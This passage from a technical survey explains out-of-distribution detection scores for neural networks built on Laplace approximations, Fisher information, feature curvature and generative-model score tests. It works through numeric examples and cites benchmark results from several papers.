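| CelebA, held-out faces | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Low-rank Laplace and local ensembles have identical values in every row, which confirms that weighting the kept eigenvectors by their eigenvalues matters little at this rank. Using the Hessian instead of the GGN changed the results by at most 0.03.

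The AUROC of 0.26 on MNIST means that clothing usually got a lower uncertainty score than the digits the network was trained on. Sketched Lanczos still reached only 0.28 with a budget of ten numbers per weight and a rank of 150. The diagonal approximation, which ignores all correlations between weights, reached 0.94. This is probably because it keeps a separate curvature for each of the 16,000 weights, including those connected to pixels that are nearly always black in MNIST but often lit in pictures of clothing. Removing a few leading directions, by contrast, leaves a score close to the squared length of the gradient, which was a poor guide to novelty in the two-weight model.

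Sketched Lanczos did better on a vision transformer with 197 million weights, trained on ImageNet with ten classes held out. It had the highest AUROC on seven of the eight held-out classes reported. Its values ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes. The test used only one trained network. Miani and colleagues left out the two classes on which no method reached 0.5, and they used the same rule to select the image corruptions for CIFAR-10. The advantage also shrinks with more memory. With the larger budget, SCOD reached 0.75 on house numbers, against 0.76 for Sketched Lanczos.

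Miani and colleagues omitted softmax confidence as a baseline because it does not apply to CelebA, where an image can have several labels. Their experiments therefore don't show whether any of these scores beats the simplest method on the other datasets. They also omitted KFAC because they knew of no version for networks with skip connections, although Sharma and colleagues had already run it on one.

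### When confidence hides the uncertainty

For a two-class network with one logit, SCOD, the Delta method and Sketched Lanczos differ mainly in how they treat the network's confidence. Sketched Lanczos estimates the variance of the logit, SCOD multiplies this variance by $p(1-p)$, and the Delta method multiplies it by $p^2(1-p)^2$. Both factors go to zero as the prediction saturates, but the logit variance does not.

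The two-pixel classifier shows how this can reverse a ranking. Its training images had only the first pixel lit, its weights are 4 and 0, and the second weight keeps its prior standard deviation of 3. Suppose that pixels can be up to three times as bright as in training. With the full posterior covariance, the scores are:

| Image | Logit | Logit variance | SCOD score | Delta standard deviation |
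|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel lit, as in training | 4 | 0.056 | 0.00099 | 0.0042 |
| Both pixels lit | 4 | 9.06 | 0.16 | 0.053 |
| Both pixels lit, three times as bright | 12 | 81.5 | 0.00050 | 0.00006 |

SCOD and the Delta method both flag the second image as unfamiliar. But they give the third image a lower score than a training image, although it differs more from the training data than the second image does. The network assigns its predicted class for the third image a probability of 99.9994 percent, yet about 9 percent of the posterior lies on weights that would reverse the decision, the same share as for the second image. If the third image belongs to the other class, the network is confidently wrong and neither method flags the error.

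The error comes from the quadratic approximation, not from the KL divergence itself. For the third image, the exact divergence averaged over the same Gaussian is about 0.4, while the quadratic formula, including its factor of one half, gives 0.00025. The formula misses the effect of large changes in the logit, as in the earlier example of a prediction at 99.9 percent. Averaging the probabilities with the probit formula also avoids the problem and lowers the confidence on the third image to 89 percent.

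Logit variance can overstate uncertainty. Tripling the brightness of a familiar image multiplies its logit variance by nine, even though the prediction becomes safer. With several classes, the summed logit variance also includes shifts shared by all the logits, which cannot change the prediction. SCOD's weighting removes both effects.

The weighting also makes the score depend on softmax confidence, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50 percent and falls as confidence rises. Sharma and colleagues write that SCOD does not directly use the network's output uncertainty, but some of its success on the MNIST classifiers could come from information that entropy already provides. Entropy alone reached 0.972 and 0.958 on those classifiers.

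The benchmark by Miani and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the output Fisher factor. They describe SCOD without it and attribute the whole difference between SCOD and local ensembles to the eigenvalue weights. A direct test would compute the posterior covariance once and compare the scores with and without the factor on the same inputs.

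## Scores based on an input's own Fisher information

SCOD weights each input's gradients by the Laplace covariance, so it needs a pass through the training data and memory for the leading eigenvectors. Other detectors use only the input Fisher $F(x)$. They rely on the assumption that a trained network is more sensitive to weight changes on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This need not be true, because an input can have a long gradient along a weight that the training data determines well, as in the two-weight example in the previous section. The assumption therefore has to be tested on trained networks.

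### The Fisher trace

The simplest way to reduce $F(x)$ to one number is to take its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Let $g_y=\nabla_w\log p(y\mid x,w)$ be the gradient for label $y$. The trace of $g_yg_y^\top$ is the squared length of $g_y$, so

$$\operatorname{Tr}F(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x,w)}\,\lVert g_y\rVert^2$$

The Fisher trace is thus the expected squared length of the gradient for a label sampled from the model's predictive distribution. It is also proportional to SCOD's score under a posterior that gives every weight the same variance.

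Giving every weight the same variance doesn't always hurt performance, even though it discards the training data's information about the weights. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the curvature in the Laplace covariance with the identity matrix and optimises the prior precision. The paper reports that this improves OOD detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and maintains calibration. With this covariance, each logit's variance is proportional to the squared length of that logit's gradient.

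Computing the trace exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes per image for ImageNet. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, gives an unbiased random estimate that needs only one. For a single input, draw a random sign $\xi_y$ for each class and differentiate

$$2\sum_y\xi_y\sqrt{p(y\mid x,w)}$$

with respect to the weights. The gradient is $\sum_y\xi_y\sqrt{p(y\mid x,w)}\;g_y$. In its squared length, the cross terms between classes average to zero over the random signs, which leaves the Fisher trace. Sun shows that the standard deviation of the estimate is at most proportional to the true value.

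The trace also depends on how the network happens to divide a function among its weights. Take a regression network with noise variance 1 and output

$$f(x)=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x_1)+w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_4x_2)$$

With all four weights equal to 1, the input $(1,0)$ has a trace of 2 and the input $(0,2)$ has a trace of 8. Changing $w_1$ to 0.1 and $w_2$ to 10 leaves every prediction the same but raises the trace of $(1,0)$ to about 100, so $(1,0)$ now ranks above $(0,2)$.

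### Feature length times uncertainty

For the last layer alone, the trace has a simple formula. Let $h$ be the vector of final features, so that the logits are $Wh+b$, and let $e_y$ be the one-hot vector for label $y$. The gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$ with respect to $W$ is the matrix $(e_y-p)\,h^\top$. The sum of its squared entries is $\lVert e_y-p\rVert^2\lVert h\rVert^2$. The features don't depend on the label, so only the first factor needs averaging. Entry $k$ of $e_y$ is 1 with probability $p_k$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p_k(1-p_k)$. Summing over the classes gives

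$$\operatorname{Tr}F_W(x)=\lVert h\rVert^2\Bigl(1-\sum_kp_k^2\Bigr)$$

Including the biases would replace $\lVert h\rVert^2$ with $\lVert h\rVert^2+1$. The second factor is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the model's predictive distribution differ. It is zero when the model assigns all probability to one class and $1-1/K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. One ordinary forward pass gives both factors.

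The two factors can push the trace in opposite directions. Suppose a training-like image has features of length 10 and class probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Its uncertainty factor is 0.185, so its trace is 18.5. An OOD image with features of length 5 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an uncertainty factor of 0.62 and a trace of 15.5. The network is much less certain about the OOD image, but its lower trace makes it seem more familiar. This combination is common if Pearce and colleagues are right that OOD images tend to produce weaker activations in the last layer.

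Longer features also scale up the logits, so the trace falls towards zero once the prediction saturates, as the input Fisher does when the input is scaled up. With two classes and no biases, lengthening $h$ in a fixed direction raises the trace until confidence reaches about 92 percent, then lowers it. A low trace can therefore result from short features or a saturated prediction, and neither implies that the input is familiar.

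### From a product to a sum

In *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that small changes to a classifier's weights alter its predictions more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. They measure this change in the Fisher–Rao metric, which uses Fisher information to define distances between probability distributions, and summarise it by the Fisher trace. From the trace, they derive a connection between feature size and output uncertainty, two signals that earlier detectors had used separately.

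According to an unofficial summary on Papernotes, a website that condenses research papers, their reasoning is that training moves the weights to a point where predictions on ID data are stable, and nothing guarantees the same stability on other data. This is plausible for classifiers because minimizing cross-entropy makes predictions on training images more confident, and confident predictions have small output curvature. It is less plausible for regression with constant noise, where the trace is the squared size of the Jacobian divided by the noise variance. Training reduces the errors, but small errors do not require small Jacobians.

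Nguyen and colleagues then turn to the limitations of the product. If one factor is close to zero, the score is close to zero whatever the other factor is. According to Papernotes, they first restrict the trace to directions that separate the classes well. With the columns of $Q$ as chosen directions among the class probabilities and the columns of $R$ as chosen directions among the features, the restricted trace is

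$$\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(Q^\top\bigl(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\bigr)Q\right)\cdot\lVert R^\top h\rVert^2$$

$Q$ comes from principal component analysis of ID predictions, and $R$ from linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions in which classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. The result is still a product.

The final method adds the signals instead. It uses three quantities: the restricted uncertainty, the squared length of the features inside the chosen subspace, and the length of the remainder outside it. It treats each quantity as a coordinate of a separate space and joins the spaces into a product manifold, on which squared distances add. It sets the weights in the sum from ID data so that each term varies equally from image to image.

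Matching the variances determines the size of each weight but not its sign. In the example above, if the uncertainty factor has a standard deviation of 0.2 on ID images and the squared feature length has one of 20, the squared length gets a weight of magnitude 0.01. Adding the weighted squared length to the uncertainty factor gives 1.19 for the familiar image and 0.87 for the OOD image, which is still the wrong order. Subtracting it gives −0.82 and 0.37, which is the right order. The detector therefore needs an assumption about whether OOD inputs have longer or shorter features than ID inputs.

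The sum is also no longer the Fisher trace of the network's weights, because that trace is a product. Any set of signals can be combined additively on a product manifold, so the geometry justifies adding them but doesn't determine which to include. Papernotes reports that the sum detected OOD images better than the subspace score, which did better than the plain trace. Nguyen and colleagues describe the final method as competitive and present the derivation as a theoretical framework for additive scores that already worked well.

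### Curvature on near and far data

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured whether trained classifiers really have higher curvature on OOD data. They computed the Hessian of the average loss over each dataset with respect to the network's weights, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers. The largest eigenvalue rose from ID to near-OOD to far-OOD data for every training set:

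| Training data | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 549 | 942 | 1,148 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |

The trace also rose, for instance from 26,834 for ID data to 46,543 for near data and 61,296 for far data on the full ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 10,578 to 25,447 and 26,034, so it barely distinguished near from far data.

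The largest eigenvalue of an averaged Hessian depends both on how sensitive individual predictions are and on how much their sensitive directions overlap. If two images each have a curvature of 1 in a single direction, the largest eigenvalue of their averaged Hessian is 1 when the directions coincide and 0.5 when they are perpendicular. A dataset of similar-looking images, such as house numbers, can have a large top eigenvalue because its images share the same sensitive directions. This overlap does not affect the trace, since the trace of an average is the average of the traces. That difference might explain why the eigenvalue more than tripled from near to far data on CIFAR-100 while the trace hardly changed.

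The loss also needs a label for each image, and none of the training classes is correct for an OOD image. Park and colleagues do not specify which labels they used in their description of the experiment. The choice does not affect the trace if the normalisation layers use their fixed test-time statistics. The label affects the Hessian only through the residual term, whose diagonal is zero in a ReLU network, so the Hessian trace equals the average Fisher trace for any labels. But the largest eigenvalue can depend on the label. In the earlier network with output $w_1w_2x$, both weights equal to 1 and $x=1$, changing the label from 0.5 to −2 doubles the largest eigenvalue from 2.5 to 5 and leaves the trace at 2.

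A detector has to work on one image at a time, so Park and colleagues also plotted the trace for individual images. ID images clustered at small values. OOD images had larger and more widely spread values, and their distributions often had several peaks. This supports the assumption behind the Fisher trace for these classifiers. The difference between near and far data is weaker evidence on ImageNet, because the benchmark sorts OOD datasets into near and far there by how hard they are to detect.

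### FOLD

Computing the Hessian trace for every new image takes too long for most uses, so Park and colleagues built their detector, FOLD, on derivatives with respect to the final features instead of the weights. They differentiate the function $\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$ twice. Its second derivatives with respect to the logits are $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, the same output Fisher as before, and it needs no label. Since the last layer is linear, the second derivatives with respect to the features are

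$$W^\top\bigl(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\bigr)W$$

Let $w_k$ be the row of $W$ for class $k$. The trace of this matrix is

$$\sum_kp_k\,\lVert w_k-\bar w\rVert^2,\qquad \bar w=\sum_jp_jw_j$$

which is the spread of the class weight vectors when each counts in proportion to its predicted probability. The features affect this quantity only through the probabilities. If the class vectors are perpendicular and have the same length $c$, it reduces to $c^2(1-\sum_kp_k^2)$, the uncertainty factor of the last-layer Fisher trace without the feature length. For the two images in the earlier failure, this gives the right order, with 0.185 for the familiar one and 0.62 for the OOD one when $c=1$.

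Saturation remains a problem, and Park and colleagues reduce it by dividing the features by a power of their own length before computing the logits:

$$\tilde h=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\alpha}},\qquad 0<\alpha\le1$$

Apart from the biases, this divides each image's logits by a constant specific to that image. Suppose a two-class network with perpendicular class vectors of length 1 gives a familiar image features of length 10 and a logit gap of 5, and an OOD image features of length 30 and a gap of 6. Without normalisation, the scores are 0.013 and 0.005, so the OOD image looks more familiar. With $\alpha=1$, the gaps become 0.5 and 0.2 and the scores 0.470 and 0.495, so the OOD image correctly scores higher. But full normalisation also removes the information in the feature length, which is useful when OOD images have shorter features. The best $\alpha$ was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and about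 0.2 on ImageNet.

A variant called AutoFOLD chooses $\alpha$ without OOD data by making artificial OOD examples from ID images. It removes the logit of the correct class, so the remaining classes share all the probability. It then picks the $\alpha$ that best separates the original predictions from the altered ones. Each altered prediction keeps the feature length of the original image, so AutoFOLD chooses $\alpha$ without any information about how feature lengths differ on real OOD data.

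Park and colleagues compared these detectors with 13 others that work on a trained network. The table gives AUROCs averaged over near and far OOD datasets, and its last column gives the average FPR95. ReAct caps unusually large activations. The nearest-neighbour method uses an input's distance to training images in feature space.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average | FPR95 |
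|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.844 | 0.487 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.862 | 0.432 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.863 | 0.477 |
| FOLD | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.857 | 0.872 | 0.424 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.891 | 0.880 | 0.879 | 0.401 |
| AutoFOLD | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.437 |

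The AUROC gain of 1.63 points and FPR95 reduction of 2.30 points in the abstract come from combining FOLD with ReAct. FOLD alone improved AUROC by 0.92 points over the best earlier method and only matched the best earlier FPR95. These results use fixed values of $\alpha$ found by manual search. When AutoFOLD chose $\alpha$ from ID images, the average AUROC fell to 0.862, level with nearest neighbours and ReAct. Park and colleagues' description of AutoFOLD as near-optimal holds on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where AutoFOLD lost two points.

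FOLD takes only slightly longer than a forward pass, whereas nearest neighbours has to search a store of training features. The benchmark did not include the Hessian trace over all the weights, so it tests a refined measure of softmax uncertainty and does not show how well the curvature in the first table would have worked as a detector.

### Sensitivity in one direction

An older score avoids the full matrix by measuring Fisher information along a single direction $v$ in weight space. Martin and Elster (2020), in *Detecting unusual input to neural networks*, call it the Fisher form:

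$$v^\top F(x)\,v=\sum_yp(y\mid x,w)\,\bigl(v^\top g_y\bigr)^2$$

A small step $\varepsilon v$ in the weights changes the prediction by a divergence of $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2$ times this value, by the KL formula from the section on curvature matrices. Martin and Elster take $v$ to be the negative gradient of the prediction's entropy, the direction that most quickly makes the network more certain of its answer. They reason that if the network is wrong about an unusual input, becoming more certain of that answer should change its predictions substantially. Once $v$ is known, two forward passes with slightly shifted weights are enough to approximate the derivatives.

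For two classes, with a logit $a$ and a probability $p$ for one class, the entropy gradient is $-a\,p(1-p)\nabla_wa$, and the Fisher form is

$$a^2\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^3\lVert\nabla_wa\rVert^4$$

The form goes to zero faster than the Fisher trace as the prediction saturates. It is also zero at a confidence of exactly 50 percent, where entropy is at its maximum and its gradient is therefore zero. For a given gradient length, the form is largest at a confidence of about 77 percent.

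Martin and Elster tested the Fisher form on photographs in six classes, such as streets, forests and glaciers. Inverting the green colour channel lowered their classifier's accuracy from about 80 to 30 percent. The Fisher form, which uses a single network, detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.76, the same as an ensemble of five networks. Dropout reached 0.72 and plain entropy 0.63. They also trained a fraud detector on card transactions with low values of one feature and used each method to detect transactions with high values. The Fisher form and the same ensemble method both reached about 0.70, while entropy and dropout reached 0.63.

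They also added increasing amounts of noise to a photograph of a street. Around when the classifier began to make mistakes, the image ranked as more unusual under the Fisher form than under the other scores. With still more noise, the top softmax probability approached 1, and every score fell towards zero, including the ensemble's. For images halfway between a 4 and a 9, the Fisher form rose as entropy did, so a high value can also come from aleatoric uncertainty.

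### Distance instead of sensitivity

Fisher information also appears in detectors that do not measure sensitivity to the weights at all. Igeood, which Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, introduced, measures how far a prediction lies from the predictions typical of each class. It uses the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions when Fisher information measures each small step:

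$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\Bigl(\sum_k\sqrt{p_kq_k}\Bigr)$$

The formula has a geometric explanation, which *Geometric Metrics for MoE Specialization* (2026) also gives. Class probabilities sum to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a unit sphere, and the shortest path along the sphere between two such points is an arc. The same change in probability covers more distance near certainty. With two classes, moving from 50 to 60 percent covers a distance of 0.20, while moving from 89 to 99 percent covers 0.48. For two nearby distributions, the squared distance is about twice the KL divergence.

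For each class, Gomes and colleagues find the centroid, the prediction with the smallest average distance to the predictions for that class's training images. They found that scoring an input by the sum of its distances to all the centroids worked slightly better than using its distance to the nearest one. A low sum indicates an OOD input, whereas with the nearest centroid a large distance does. For example, with ten classes and centroids close to certainty, a confident prediction is at distance 0 from one centroid and $\pi$ from the other nine, for a total of 28.3. A prediction that gives every class 10 percent is at distance 2.5 from each, for a total of 25.0. In this basic form the score depends only on the logits, so a confident mistake gets the same score as a confident correct answer.

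A version with access to the network's intermediate layers models each class's features as Gaussian and uses the Fisher–Rao distance between Gaussians. Gomes and colleagues report that, when tuned on OOD data, it improved on an earlier Gaussian method by 11.2 percent in the average share of OOD inputs detected at a threshold that keeps 95 percent of ID inputs. When it was tuned on adversarially altered ID images instead, the gain was 2.5 percent, so most of the larger gain came from knowing something about the OOD data in advance.

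### Why high likelihood is a poor test

A generative model assigns a probability density $p(x\mid w)$ to the input itself, but flagging low-density inputs as OOD works badly in practice. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier result that deep generative models consistently give OOD data higher likelihoods than their training data.

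*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) explains why the most probable input may not be typical. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian over these numbers, with zero as mid-grey. The density is highest for a uniformly grey image, but nearly all samples lie close to a shell of radius $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ around it, because their squared distance from it averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of only 78. The model would almost never generate the grey image, although its log density is about 1,536 higher than that of a typical sample. A typicality test therefore flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods.

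Density also depends on the units of the data. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale changes the density at each image by a factor that depends on the image, which can change how the images rank by density. But the factor does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient $g=\nabla_w\log p(x\mid w)$. A score computed from $g$ therefore stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of data coordinates.

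### The score test

A classical statistical test uses this gradient, which statisticians call the score:

$$g^\top F^{-1}g$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information of the generative model, the average of $gg^\top$ over inputs drawn from the model. If an input comes from the model, $g$ has mean zero and covariance $F$, so multiplying by $F^{-1}$ puts all directions on the same scale, and the expected value of the statistic is the number of parameters. A much larger value means that some change to the weights would make the input considerably more likely.

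The inverse Fisher information matters when some features vary less than others under the model. Take a Gaussian model of two pixels with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and let its two means be the parameters. An image that differs from the mean only in the first pixel, by three standard deviations, has a score statistic of 9. One that differs only in the second, by one standard deviation, has a statistic of 1. Their squared gradient lengths are 9 and 100, so plain gradient length wrongly ranks the second image as more unusual.

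The test detects only departures that some parameter can describe. For the 3,072-number Gaussian with its means as parameters, the grey image has a gradient of zero and therefore a statistic of zero, which only a two-sided test would flag. If the parameter is instead a single variance shared by all the pixels, the same image has a statistic of 1,536, against an expected value of 1. An image with one number at 55.4 and the rest at zero would pass both of these tests and the typicality test, because its distance from the centre is typical. The test does detect this image if every number has its own variance parameter, because the statistic is then about 4.7 million, against an expected 3,072.

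In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin and colleagues (2022) combine the score test with a typicality test, so the detector uses both the likelihood and its gradient. They merge the two results with Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values. For independent tests, p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 combine to 0.026. Treating detection as a statistical test also lets users directly control the false-alarm rate on ID data.

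For a deep generative model, $F$ is too large to invert, so Dauncey and colleagues approximate it. Their intuition is that OOD data should produce larger gradients, and they treat measuring gradient size as an approximation to the Fisher information metric. They find that the Fisher matrix has large diagonal values, and they use the gradient length in each layer as a separate signal. This prevents a layer with large gradients from dominating the others, but the problem from the two-pixel example remains within each layer.

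SCOD has nearly the same form as the score test, with the Laplace covariance in place of $F^{-1}$ and an average over labels drawn from the model. It needs the average because a new input to a classifier has no label, whereas for a generative model the input itself is the observation. The prior precision also lets SCOD handle flat directions, where $F$ is zero and cannot be inverted.

### Derivatives with respect to the data

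Diffusion models do not directly provide a likelihood. They learn the gradient of the log density with respect to the image, another quantity known as the score. SCOPED, the detector that Barkley and colleagues propose, compares the squared length of this gradient with the curvature of the log density:

$$T(x)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_x\log p(x)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla_x^2\log p(x)}$$

The numerator and the denominator have the same average over samples from $p$, by the identity that gives the Fisher information its two equivalent expressions, so their ratio should be close to 1 on typical data. For a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio equals $\lVert x\rVert^2/(d\sigma^2)$, which is 1 on the shell and 0 at the grey image.

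This is Fisher information about shifts of the whole distribution in image space. It doesn't measure how well the training data determined the weights, and unlike the gradient, it depends on the coordinates used for the data. When pixels differ in variance, those that vary least dominate the ratio.

On simulated humanoid robots, a model trained on walking or standing data gave ratios close to 1 for the task it was trained on, and higher, more scattered ratios for the other task. On images, the typical value varied with the dataset, the model and the amount of noise. Barkley and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution of $T$ on ID images at two noise levels and flag an input if its value is improbable at either, rather than relying on closeness to 1. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and celebrity faces, this method achieved competitive or better AUROCs with about a tenth as many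 model evaluations as most earlier diffusion methods. However, the results depended strongly on which dataset the diffusion model was trained on.

*DUO* (2026) describes a related detector that measures how a diffusion model's internal features respond to small changes in its input. It perturbs the input in several random directions, collects the changes in the features, and adds up the largest squared singular values of the resulting matrix. This captures the strongest responses without computing the full Jacobian. The detector also uses the model's error when removing noise from the image. Like SCOPED, it measures sensitivity to the data, not to the weights.

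### The statistics side by side

Most of the scores based on weight gradients have the form $g^\top Mg$ and differ in the matrix $M$. For classifiers, $g$ is the gradient of a log probability, and the score is averaged over labels drawn from the model. For local ensembles, $g$ is the gradient of the prediction. The fourth column of the table lists changes that do not affect the ranking of inputs when the matrices are exact.

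| Score | $M$ | Work for a new input | Ranking unaffected by | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | Identity | One backward pass per class, or one for a random estimate | Rotations of weight space | Long gradients along well-determined weights |
| Last-layer trace | Identity, last layer only | Forward pass | Scaling features up and the last layer down | Short features cancel high uncertainty |
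| Fisher form | $vv^\top$, with $v$ set by the input | One backward and a few forward passes | Rotations of weight space | Near zero for saturated predictions |
| SCOD | Laplace covariance | One backward pass per output, stored eigenvectors | Linear changes of the weights, if the prior changes too | Near zero for saturated predictions |
| Local ensembles | Projector onto flat directions | One backward pass per output, stored eigenvectors | Rotations of weight space | Wrong number of eigenvectors |
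| Score test | Inverse Fisher | One backward pass, approximate inverse | Smooth changes of weight or data coordinates | Departures that no parameter describes |
| Layer-wise gradient lengths | Identity within each layer | One backward pass | Smooth changes of data coordinates | Precisely known features dominate |
| FOLD | None (feature derivatives) | Forward pass | Scaling features up and the last layer down, if $\alpha=0$ | Wrong $\alpha$ for the dataset |
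| Igeood, logits only | None (distance between predictions) | Forward pass | Any weight change that preserves the outputs | Confident mistakes look typical |
| SCOPED | None (data derivatives) | Forward pass and one Jacobian product per noise level | Scaling all pixels equally | OOD inputs with an ordinary ratio |

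## Whether these scores detect out-of-distribution inputs

Using a Laplace approximation to detect OOD inputs relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The prediction for an OOD input depends on weight directions that the training data left undetermined, while predictions for ID inputs do not.
2. The approximate posterior is wide in those directions.
3. The score rises with that width.

The two-pixel classifier satisfies all three premises, so lighting the pixel that was black in training raises the logit variance from 0.056 to 9.06. In real networks, each premise can fail. Even when they fail, a detector can do well on a benchmark, because softmax confidence alone separates many out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones.

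### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training does not require a classifier to learn what distinguishes its training classes from everything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95 percent of images correctly. The final features of dog pictures overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the training features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. A smaller network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident on dogs as on trucks.

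To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. They tested it on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. Even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this gap irreducible for any method that uses those features.

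Last-layer Laplace is such a method. For a regression network with final features $h$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, its output variance is

$$v(x)=h^\top\Bigl(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_n h_nh_n^\top+\delta I\Bigr)^{-1}h$$

This is a squared distance from the origin in feature space that gives less weight to directions common among the training features $h_n$. An image of a dog that produces the same features as an image of a cat therefore gets the same variance.

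The limit does not apply to scores computed from all the weights. Two images can have the same final features but different Jacobians, because the derivatives with respect to earlier weights depend on earlier activations. A nonlinear classifier might also separate features that a linear one cannot. So far, however, the earlier layers have not helped much. Sharma and colleagues detected out-of-distribution inputs better from the last layers than from the whole network on five of their six problems.

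An in-distribution input can also depend on poorly determined weights. Suppose one of the 1,000 training images in the two-pixel example had both pixels lit. Such images would then belong to the training distribution, but one confidently predicted example adds little curvature. With the output curvature unchanged, the logit variance for such an image falls only from 9.06 to about 7.8, so a detector would still flag it. The flag is a reasonable warning about the prediction but a false alarm for OOD detection.

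A score that includes aleatoric uncertainty also wrongly flags ambiguous in-distribution images as out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A purely epistemic score should avoid this error, which is the main reason to prefer one.

### The prior and the space away from the data

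The argument also requires plausible weight settings to disagree wherever data is missing. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that even exact Bayesian inference does not guarantee this. Suppose that the only candidate functions are $y=x$ and $y=x+1$, and that all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. A few precise observations identify the correct function, so no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even at $x=100$, far from the data.

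A neural network can represent many more functions than two. Which of them remain plausible away from the data depends on the prior over functions, which follows from the architecture and the prior on the weights. To study this without approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning used infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian regression is a Gaussian process with an exact posterior. They compared the kernels of these networks with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

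$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Under the RBF kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, and a training point reduces it only within a distance of roughly $\ell$. The posterior variance therefore behaves much like a constant minus an estimate of the data density, which makes it suitable for OOD detection. Under the kernel of a ReLU network, the prior variance grows with the length of the input vector, and the covariance does not fall steadily with distance. When the training points formed two concentric rings, the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings, while the ReLU network did so in neither. Sampling the posterior of networks of ordinary width gave similar results.

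On images, this difference did not carry over. D'Angelo and Henning fitted each kernel to 1,000 images of two MNIST digits, such as 0 and 1, and used the posterior standard deviation to detect other digits and pictures of clothing. The AUROCs, averaged over five pairs of digits, were:

| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell=1$ | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $\ell=5$ | 0.892 | 0.979 |
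| RBF, $\ell=10$ | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel did about as well as the best RBF kernels, so uncertainty that does not track the data density can still detect OOD images. D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's weakness here to Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between images. The ReLU kernel may have scored 0.995 because clothing fills more of the picture than a pen stroke does, so its input vectors are longer and have a larger prior variance.

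D'Angelo and Henning argue that a high AUROC on a set of OOD inputs is not evidence that an approximation is close to the exact posterior, unless one knows how well the exact posterior would detect those inputs. In regression tests by Foong and colleagues, for example, sampled Laplace's error bars were too wide everywhere but looked good in one of the gaps.

They also argue that generalisation and OOD detection can conflict. On noisy samples of a sine wave, a periodic kernel had a lower test error than the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher log evidence (−23.5 against −27.6). But the periodic kernel's error bars stay narrow far beyond the data, because it assumes that the pattern repeats. Choosing the prior by maximising the evidence, as Laplace methods often do, would therefore select the model that is worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs. If the wave really does repeat, that model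 is right to be confident about those inputs, even though they are OOD.

One response is to choose the prior over functions directly. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, replace the Gaussian prior on the weights with a Gaussian process prior whose mean $m$ and kernel $K$ the user specifies. During training, weight decay gives way to the penalty

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(f(C)-m(C)\bigr)^\top K(C,C)^{-1}\bigl(f(C)-m(C)\bigr)$$

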